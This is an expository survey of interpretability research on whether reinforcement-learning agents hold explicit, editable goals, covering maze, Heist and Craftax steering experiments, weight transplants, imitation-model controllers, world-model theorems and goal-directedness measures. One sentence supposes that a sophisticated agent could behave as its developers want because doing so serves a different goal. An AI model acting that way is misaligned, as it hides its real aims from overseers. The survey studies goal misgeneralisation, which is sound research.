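Linear probes identified the agent's current target with 97–99% accuracy in the middle layers, but only 76.8% in the second-last layer. Probes for the direction of movement were most accurate in the second-last layer, at 67.3%. The researcher interprets this as evidence that the network first identifies the target and then computes how to reach it. But the picture shows which keys are left, and the agent collects them in nearly the same order each time, so the probes may have detected only which objects were visible.

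### What redirected the Heist agent

If activation strength marks the agent's target, changing it should change the target. To test this, the researcher put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, then added the same number to every activation in a layer. The table shows the best results for two of the layers.

| Layer | Number added | Object collected | Share of trials |
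|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Late | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Late | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Early | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Early | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

The agent still navigated competently after most of these edits. More targeted methods, including vectors like those used on the maze agent, had been much less effective. But nobody could have predicted which number would send the agent to which object. The red key needed a large negative number in one layer and a small positive one in the other, and the gem was hard to select except in the first layer, where the success rate reached 50%.

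The researcher proposes that negative activations mark the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects, with a jump at each collection. Adding a positive number could therefore make the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. This fits the result for the green key, but the researcher acknowledges that it doesn't explain why adding a negative number led to the red key.

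The researcher tested the role of location with a more precise intervention, setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Zero is within the normal range for these channels, so the objection about unnatural activations is weaker here than for the large additions.

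This shows that the network uses the channels to decide where to go. It is less clear whether the negative values themselves mean "go here". Setting an area to zero may erase everything those channels encode about it, including that it contains a key. If so, the experiment is another way of hiding the cheese. Either way, the experiment directed the agent to a place rather than to a kind of object. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one small network.

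### Four candidate goals in Craftax

The maze and Heist agents solve short tasks with a fixed end. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports an attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, many of which require earlier ones. To make a pickaxe, for instance, it needs a crafting table, which requires wood. The researcher chose the game because an agent that could reason towards any of these achievements might do better than one with a separate habit for each.

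The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights that acts on a stored list of recent observations. It trained with PPO for a billion steps. The researcher trained linear probes on its activations to predict four things that might serve as its current goal:

- the next achievement it would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next visible square it would interact with

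The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. (The post shows the accuracies in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.) What the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make its next step obvious. For example, if it has wood and is standing beside a crafting table, a probe can predict that it is about to craft something without any information about its intentions. The researcher also used the probes' directions as steering vectors, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

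The probe results are too weak to support the post's conclusion that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. An agent that worked out "gather wood next" from its observation, stored that decision and acted on it would produce the same tie between the two kinds of probe, because the observation would already be enough to predict the label. A tie at high accuracy therefore can't show whether the agent represents an explicit goal. A more informative test would probe only the moments when two next steps are equally reasonable and the agent's choice can't be predicted from the observation.

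The failure of steering is better evidence, but it is also limited because the direction that best predicts a choice may not be the one the policy uses, as in Cao's experiment with the three corridors.

### Transplanting weights

The researcher then looked for goals in the weights. The researcher first trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with one of 12 new sources of reward, such as killing cows, making torches, mining coal and placing stone on water. A penalty discouraged changes to the weights during this training. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its score on the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

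Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained agent's 5 million weights into the original agent was enough to make it do as well as the retrained one. The weights for related tasks overlapped, especially those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When the researcher repeated the retraining five times with the same reward, many of the same weights changed each time, although five random selections would have had almost none in common. An agent that received two sets of weights mostly pursued both tasks.

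The researcher considers the results inconclusive about whether these are "goal weights". The retrained weights may make the agent value coal more highly, or they may just strengthen the reflexes that lead it to mine nearby coal. The number of weights is small partly because the penalty pushed the training to change as little as possible. The transplanted weights also came from agents trained on the new reward, so their success shows where that training made its changes but doesn't establish where the original agent kept a goal.

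The researcher leans towards the view that the agent has "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes" rather than general, long-term reasoning that a different goal could redirect. The main reason is that each set of weights was specific to one task, and no common set could be redirected to any chosen goal. All the tasks also used abilities the agent already had from its ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could give an agent a new kind of goal.

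### Subtracting a second reward

An earlier attempt to isolate an objective by retraining failed more completely. The researcher trained an agent on one reward for a long time, producing a network M₁, then trained it on a different reward in the same environment, producing M₂. The agent should already have understood its environment by the end of the first stage, so the second stage should have changed mainly its objective. The difference between the two sets of weights, M₂ − M₁, should then have shown where the objective was.

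This would work only if the agent calculated its behaviour afresh from an objective and a model of the world. If training had built the behaviour directly into the weights, the second reward would have changed the behaviour along with any objective. It might also have led the network to represent some parts of the environment in more detail and others in less. The researcher concluded that the difference between the weights combined all these changes.

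The next idea was to reverse the change:

M* = M₁ − (M₂ − M₁)

If adding the difference makes the agent seek the second reward, subtracting it might make the agent avoid that reward. Subtraction damages the agent's skills, so the researcher briefly retrained M* on the first reward to restore them. The retrained agent did not visibly tend to avoid the second reward.

In hindsight, the researcher thought the mistake was assuming that opposite changes in weights produce opposite goals. Suppose, for example, that an agent's attraction to apples is max(0, w), where w is a single weight. If the second round of training raises w from 0 to 1, the attraction also rises from 0 to 1. The opposite change would lower w from 0 to −1, but the attraction would stay at 0, so the agent would ignore apples instead of avoiding them. The maze agent's activations had a similar asymmetry, since subtracting the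 cheese vector had a large effect and adding it had none.

The researcher suggested retraining many copies of M₁ on unrelated rewards and combining the changes, so that those specific to one reward would cancel out. A plain average might also cancel the changes to the objective, because each reward would push it in a different direction. Looking for weights that change under every reward, regardless of direction, would be safer. The Craftax experiments came close to this. They found task-specific sets of weights rather than a common set that could be redirected to any goal, although the overlaps between tasks mean that some mechanisms may be shared.

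Above all, the researcher stressed deciding what counts as an objective before searching for one. A network might contain only a pointer to something in its environment, with no stored description of a goal. Or it might contain only habits that earn reward, without any objective, which readers of the account thought especially likely in small agents. One reader suggested starting with an abstract model of how the agent works, including its surroundings, and then testing which parts of the network correspond to parts of the model. Another issue is distinguishing final goals from steps towards them. If a person wants a banana as part of a larger plan, removing that desire may lead them to find another way to carry out the plan.

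### Subgoals in models that imitate agents

The clearest case of researchers being able to set a goal involves networks that learned by imitation rather than from reward. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained sequence models to predict the actions of expert agents. In one environment, the experts had to visit coloured squares on a 7-by-7 grid in a given order. In the other, they had a similar task but controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained what the experts saw and did, but did not include rewards or indicate where the experts were going.

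In the grid, each task combined four possible subgoals, each consisting of two colours to visit in succession. A linear probe predicted the expert's current subgoal from the model's activations. In a six-layer model, its accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% roughly halfway through, compared with about 25% for guessing. The main text describes the subgoals as strongly decodable through the last layer, but the appendix reports that accuracy fell near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

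The probe's 50% accuracy is better than it may sound, because an expert's first few steps may be consistent with several destinations, which makes a perfect score impossible. The probe became more confident in the right subgoal as an episode went on. The comparison between layers suggests that the model was doing some of the inference itself, because an early layer has access to the same history. A probe given the expert's recent path would be a stronger baseline.

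Kobayashi and colleagues then used these models to pursue subgoals. For each subgoal g they trained a controller, which is a table of weights U⁽ᵍ⁾ that changes the activations e at one layer:

e → e + U⁽ᵍ⁾e

The researchers trained only the controllers and kept the models' weights fixed. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, but the change a controller makes depends on the current activations. By switching the controllers on in the right order, the researchers got the models to complete tasks with longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the subgoals could also be decoded in later layers. Presumably, the network has already turned much of the subgoal into specific movements by those layers, so changing the subgoal there has less effect.

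These first controllers needed labels for the subgoals. In the next experiment, a further network, the metacontroller, learned to produce controllers without any labels. During this training it could read each recording all the way to the end, including the part that the model had not yet reached. It combined each proposed code z̃ₜ for a controller with the previous one:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

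The metacontroller keeps the old controller when βₜ is near 0 and switches to a new one when βₜ is near 1. It received no signal during training about when the subgoals changed, but it learned to switch at almost exactly those moments. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the model together instead of keeping the model fixed, the switches no longer lined up with the subgoal changes. This is good evidence that the fixed model already contained a structure that matched the subgoals.

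The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose the codes instead of individual movements, rewarding only completed sequences. Choosing individual movements at random would complete a sequence about once in a million attempts, so standard training made no progress. Training with the codes reached a high success rate.

Although the codes clearly influenced where the robot went, they did not reliably control it. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the robot reached a particular colour, and inserted them in new situations. Inserting the code for one colour partway through a run raised the share of runs that reached it from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never appeared one after the other in the training data, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

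The controllers are also additions to the model. Each has thousands of weights trained to produce behaviour that suits its subgoal, so part of the competence may lie in the controller rather than the model. Their success shows that the model's activations offer a convenient way to direct it towards a subgoal, but not that the model normally chooses actions in the same way.

### An explicit goal, several goals or reflexes?

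The three hypotheses set out at the start predict different results from these edits. If the agent has an explicit goal, a researcher should be able to replace it. If it has several goals, a researcher should be able to strengthen one without damaging the others. If it has only reflexes, a researcher should still be able to strengthen or weaken particular responses, but should find no general setting for the goal.

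| Agent | Edits that redirected it | Edits that failed or did little | Closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Moving or hiding the apparent cheese; adding the top-right vector | Targets far from the usual route | Several goals |
| Heist | Adding a number to a whole layer; setting areas to zero | Vectors for particular objects | Several goals, in a learned order |
| Craftax | Transplanting retrained weights | Steering along the probes' directions | Reflexes |
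| Retrained on a second reward | None | Reversing the change in weights | None |
| Imitation models | Trained controllers | Reused codes, in most runs | Explicit subgoals |

The maze agent also partly fits the hypothesis of an explicit goal, because changing where the cheese appears to be sends the mouse down a different route, including around walls. Reflexes as simple as "turn right at a junction" can't easily explain that. But an agent driven only by an explicit goal of reaching the cheese would not head for an empty corner when it could see the cheese. The maze agent may be best described as having one explicitly represented target and a separate tendency to head for the corner, with circumstances determining which is stronger. More elaborate reflexes remain a possible explanation, since the agent calculates each move from scratch, with no memory.

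The Heist results are weaker evidence that the agent has several goals. Its preference for blue, then green, then red could come from three goals that are active in turn, or from a single procedure that always goes to the next marked area. Zeroing the arms would have the same effect in either case. An experiment that changed the order without changing anything about the locations would help distinguish these explanations.

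Reflexes are the simplest explanation of what the researcher found in the Craftax agent, but mostly because the search for anything else found nothing. The failure to find a separate, replaceable goal in that agent does not rule out planning. The Sokoban agent plans many moves ahead, but the same search would probably have failed on it too, because the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into its planning procedure.

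Differences in training may explain why the imitation models came closest to having a goal that researchers could set. These models were trained on recordings of experts with different subgoals, and could predict the experts' actions well only by inferring which subgoal each was pursuing. The maze agent similarly needed to represent the cheese's location, which changed from level to level, but not what it was looking for, which was always cheese. Editing its activations could change the location but not the kind of object it sought. The Craftax agent fits this pattern less well. Its next achievement changed constantly, yet steering still failed, perhaps because the observation usually made the next step obvious. No researcher in these studies got a reinforcement learning agent, without further training on a new reward, to seek a kind of object it had not already learned to approach.

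## What a decoded concept shows about a goal

Even if a linear probe can decode the cheese's location almost perfectly from a maze agent's activations, showing that the agent has the goal of reaching the cheese takes much more evidence. The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | In the maze | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A probe can locate the cheese | Better predictions on unseen mazes than the baselines give |
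| The policy uses it | Changing the cheese signal changes the agent's moves | An intervention, compared with random edits |
| It guides the agent towards an outcome | Moving the signal brings the agent to the new place | An intervention whose effect on the whole route the researcher predicted |
| It does so in changed circumstances | The agent still gets there when the cheese is somewhere new or the usual route is blocked | Tests unlike training, in which rival goals would lead elsewhere |
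| The agent wants the outcome for itself | The agent seeks cheese that leads to nothing else | Tests that cut the link between the outcome and whatever it used to lead to |

An agent can use a concept without having it as a goal. The CoinRun agent used its buzzsaw signal to avoid buzzsaws, and an agent heading for the corner of a maze might use the cheese as a landmark. An agent can also pursue something that no probe has found, so a failed probe does not rule out that the agent uses or pursues the concept.

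### How much each result should change a researcher's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. For two hypotheses, "seeks the cheese" and "seeks the corner", it states:

new odds = old odds × P(result | seeks the cheese) / P(result | seeks the corner)

The probabilities below are invented. Each row starts from even odds.

| Result | If it seeks the cheese | If it seeks the corner | Ratio | New probability of "seeks the cheese" |
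|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the cheese's position | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Moving the cheese signal redirects the agent | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| The agent goes to cheese placed far from the corner | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |

The probe's success is only weak evidence that the agent seeks the cheese, because the cheese is also in every picture a corner-seeking agent receives, and there is little reason for that agent to discard it. A more accurate probe would not help, since it would probably be just as accurate on a corner-seeking agent. Failure would be more informative, although it is unlikely. It would have a probability of 0.05 if the agent seeks the cheese and 0.10 if it seeks the corner, so observing it would lower the probability that the agent seeks the cheese from 50% to 33%.

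Decoding a concept is stronger evidence of a goal when we would be unlikely to find the concept if the agent had the rival goal. For example, an agent might see the cheese only at the first step, and a corner-seeker would gain nothing by remembering the cheese's position. If the probability of finding that position in memory later is 0.90 for a cheese-seeker and 0.20 for a corner-seeker, a successful probe raises the probability that the agent seeks cheese from 50% to 82%.

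Multiplying all three ratios in the table gives odds of 152 to 1, but this is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. They probably aren't, because a corner-seeker that uses the cheese as a landmark would follow the edited signal and would also tend to go to cheese in an unusual place. If corner-seekers that follow the edit go to the distant cheese 80% of the time rather than 10%, the combined odds fall to 19 to 1.

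The conclusion also depends on which hypotheses are considered. Suppose a third, "is drawn to both", is added, all three start at one in three, and the intervention succeeds on an agent drawn to both with probability 0.70. A successful intervention then leaves "seeks the cheese" at 52%, "is drawn to both" at 45% and "seeks the corner" at 3%. This nearly rules out "seeks the corner" but barely distinguishes the other two hypotheses, and the evidence about the real maze agent is in roughly the same state.

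### Why capable agents encode what they don't pursue

Two theorems make it less surprising that an agent that seeks the corner would encode the cheese. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Somebody changes how the environment works, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not making the best decision.

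If the agent has no regret under any change of this kind, for almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct everything that affects its utility, including what causes what. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

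The theorem requires robustness to changes in every variable, which is demanding for any real agent. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. This excludes mazes, where every move changes the agent's position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

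*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does cover sequences of actions. Its agent receives a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one", and sees the whole state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The proof recovers those rules from which half the agent chooses when given either-or goals.

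In an invented example, a robot must step on a loose tile ten times. Its first move commits it to succeeding either if the tile tips at most k times or if it tips more than k times. If a perfect robot picks "more than" when k is 2 and "at most" when k is 3, the probability that the tile tips on each step must be between about 26% and 36%. More steps on the tile would narrow the range.

In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the policy. If the agent can handle goals with up to n stages, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible, then

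|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent needs to achieve only immediate outcomes, nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from its policy, even if the agent is optimal. They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered rules were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

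Both theorems show that a policy's choices contain the information, but neither concerns activations. The information could still be scattered through the network in a form that no simple probe can read. Richens and colleagues add that the agent need not use its world model to plan. An agent with a single task, like the CoinRun agent, does not meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, so it may need to know much less.

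The recovered rules are the same whatever the agent's goal is. An agent going to the cheese and an agent going to the corner need information about the same walls. The more capable and general an agent is, the more concepts a researcher should expect to decode from it, and the less each successful probe shows about its goal.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Different combinations of goal and world model can produce the same policy, so observing the policy alone doesn't determine either one. For example, a mouse that turns left may want the cheese and expect it on the left, or dislike cheese and expect it on the right.

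Even a complete world model does not determine an agent's goal, as Ng and Russell pointed out when they formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and always walks right, where the coin has always been during training, could be trying to reach the coin or just trying to go right.

| Reward | Is walking right optimal in training? | Best behaviour if the coin moves to the left end |
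|---|---|---|
| +1 for the coin | Yes | Walk left |
| +10 for the coin | Yes | Walk left |
| +1 for the right-hand end | Yes | Walk right |
| 0 for everything | Yes, like everything else | Anything |

No experiment on behaviour could distinguish the first two rewards, because they express the same preference between policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between a sentence and its meaning from linguistics. A reward function is like a sentence, and the preference it expresses is its meaning, so "+1 for the coin" and "+10 for the coin" are different sentences with the same meaning. A researcher can ignore the difference and concentrate on rewards that rank policies differently, such as those for the coin and the right-hand end.

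Some rewards look much less alike and still make the same behaviour optimal. Abel and Ho imagine a runner preparing for a marathon who also rewards herself for running faster than the day before. If she adds only that bonus, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up forever. If she also penalises herself equally for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel, and her best plan is whatever best prepares her for the marathon. An agent might therefore represent intermediate rewards that look nothing like the intended one and still behave identically.

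There are also goals that no reward for individual states and actions can express. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, presses button A or B in each, and has the goal of using the same button in both. The policies "A, A" and "B, B" are good, and "A, B" and "B, A" are bad. The two good policies together contain the same four button presses as the two bad ones, so their total value is the same, and the good policies can't both score higher than the bad ones. This is the exclusive-or problem that the linear probe could not solve. A researcher who searched such an agent for a reward attached to each button press could not find one that fits, even though the agent would have a goal.

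Testing an agent in many environments narrows down what its goal could be. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal, generalises perfectly and sees everything, and the researcher can design its environments. Real agents don't meet these conditions. An agent may fail to reach its goal because it lacks the skill, and a sophisticated one could behave as its developers want because doing so serves a different goal.

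### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a given goal, U, explains an agent's behavior, rather than which goal the agent has. Its measure quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by calculating how much better the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing U predicts the agent's decisions than random guessing does.

They first need to know what pursuing U would look like at every level of skill. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, such a policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where a larger β means greater skill. If q stands for any of these policies and the agent has k actions to choose from, the score of a policy π is

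MEG = max over q of the average, under π, of Σ [ln q(action) − ln(1/k)]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.)

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score the maximum, 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's choices are to be accidental. They mention that a minus sign could mark cases where the mouse runs away.

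On this measure, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for both "reach the cheese" and "be on the right" if the cheese is always on the right. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse scores 0 for "reach the cheese" and still scores 0.69 for "be on the right". The measure can therefore expose a misgeneralised goal, but only with recordings in which the two goals sometimes require different actions.

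In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, including that every behaviour scores 0 if there is no cheese in the maze. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because an agent that cannot affect an outcome gives no evidence of pursuing it. But a mouse might still want cheese it can't get, and its behaviour would not reveal that.

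A more serious problem is how finely to specify the goal. The mouse might want any cheese or only this piece, and it might want to eat it now or merely to have it. Adding one more condition always produces a slightly different goal, and finitely many tests can't distinguish them all. Probes have the same difficulty when two labels coincide. The measure also treats the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete, one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, and the calculations needed to allow for this grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This would affect studies of team games or Diplomacy.

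Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly points out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

A researcher has to choose the candidate goals. But once the researcher has chosen "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", and placed the cheese far from the corner, everyone can agree on where the mouse went. The choice limits what researchers can learn from the measure, but it doesn't make the results arbitrary.

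### Predicting preferences from training

An agent's training history can also be evidence about its goal, and could give better starting odds than the even odds used above. Brown and Young tried to predict which coloured shape a maze agent would go for, knowing only which objects it had trained on and in what order.

They gave each colour and each shape a hidden value, ten values in all, and assumed that an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. With two objects in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching A first is

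exp(v_A) / [exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1]

where the 1 allows for reaching neither. To predict the hidden values, Brown and Young simulated training as a series of small changes that make reaching the target more likely. Without distracting objects, the changes stop when the target's value reaches a fixed level.

Suppose the level is 2, all values start at 0, and every feature learns equally fast. (The numbers are invented.)

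| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second stage, red already supplies half of the value the ring needs, so the ring's shape gains little. The agent still prefers the red cross, although it was trained most recently for the red ring. Real agents showed the same general pattern. A feature shared by both targets grew stronger and held back the new feature, and the order of training affected the result.

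In the full model, agents can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by 298 agents. The average KL divergence between its predictions and the agents' choices was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.092 for scores fitted to each agent's own choices. A version that used only the last stage of training did worse, at 0.204. A version that left out the order of the stages reached 0.153, so order has a small effect. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance (0.185 against 0.378).

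The hidden values are part of a model of the agents' behaviour, and nobody has shown that the networks contain them. They suggest what to look for, such as an internal signal for "cross" that grows stronger at the stage of training the model predicts. The experiments used one kind of network, one training method and one training run per history, so the particular values may not apply to other agents.

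### Beliefs and desires

A probe recovers a content, such as "the cheese is on the left", which the agent could believe or want to be true. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls for "propositional interpretability", which would explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to such contents, including beliefs and desires. Readers of the maze study argued over this distinction when they asked whether channel 55 held a motivation or only a belief about the cheese's location.

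Beliefs and desires should respond differently to evidence. Suppose a researcher plants the signal "cheese on the left" in an agent's memory, and the agent goes left and finds nothing. If the signal works as a belief, it should change and the agent should look elsewhere, but if it works as a desire to be on the left, it should persist. Researchers can't run this test on the maze agent because it has no memory, so an edit lasts only as long as they keep repeating it.

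A belief should also be able to combine with different goals. MemoryDT's "key" signal led the agent to the key or the ball depending on the requested reward, which makes the signal more like a belief or an instruction than a desire. A signal that attracted the agent whatever else changed would be a better candidate for a desire. Arghal and colleagues apply Chalmers's approach to a language model, but they supplied its goal themselves and decoded its map and plans. Decoding an attitude that nobody supplied would be a much harder test.

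### Means and ends

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing the value of an outcome. In an example Abel and Ho describe, an experimenter moves the water that a rat has learned to find. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it is acting out of habit. Most trained policies can't take this test directly, because they do not observe reward and their weights no longer change. The sphere-visiting agent did observe its rewards, and it kept following its partner through repeated penalties, which looks like a habit by the standard applied to rats.

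Even a genuine goal may be only a means to something else. To find out, the researcher has to make the means useless and see whether the agent still pursues it. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B this way in a grid containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. However, it made few mistakes, and some of those moves would have been towards the key by chance. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

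These results suggest that the model values the key to some extent for its own sake, but it might also have expected to need the key later. The same doubt applies to the Heist agent's trips to the blue key after every lock is gone. If probes clearly show that an agent's activations encode the absence of a locked door, and interventions show that the policy uses this information, a mistaken belief becomes a poor explanation for fetching the key. The remaining explanations are habit and a goal of getting the key for its own sake, and blocking the usual route to the key would help to distinguish them.

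### One objective or many drives

Researchers who worry about mesa-optimisation expect a capable agent to have one explicit objective, while proponents of shard theory expect it to have many context-dependent drives. The dispute is hard to settle because any set of drives can be rewritten as one objective with enough conditions attached ("cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner"). The two views differ in substance only if they predict different behaviour in new situations or different results from editing the network.

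An example from Abel and Ho suggests a behavioural test. A rat's goal can be to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, or to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat combines the goals, it will plan a route that collects all three cheeses. If it averages the two routes, it may walk between the small cheeses straight to the big one, missing both small ones. If an agent collected all three in an unfamiliar layout, its behaviour would be hard to explain as a set of separately learned responses. Missing the small cheeses would not rule out a single objective, since the agent might be bad at planning.

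Edits to the maze, Heist and Craftax agents have not revealed a single replaceable objective, but all three are small agents with narrow training.

Consistent choices don't show that an agent has a single objective either. Brown and Young's agents chose as consistently as such an agent might, but separate values for colours and shapes, acquired at different stages of training, also predicted their choices well. If capable agents are similar, finding one thing that an agent pursues will not reveal what it does when a different combination of features appears.
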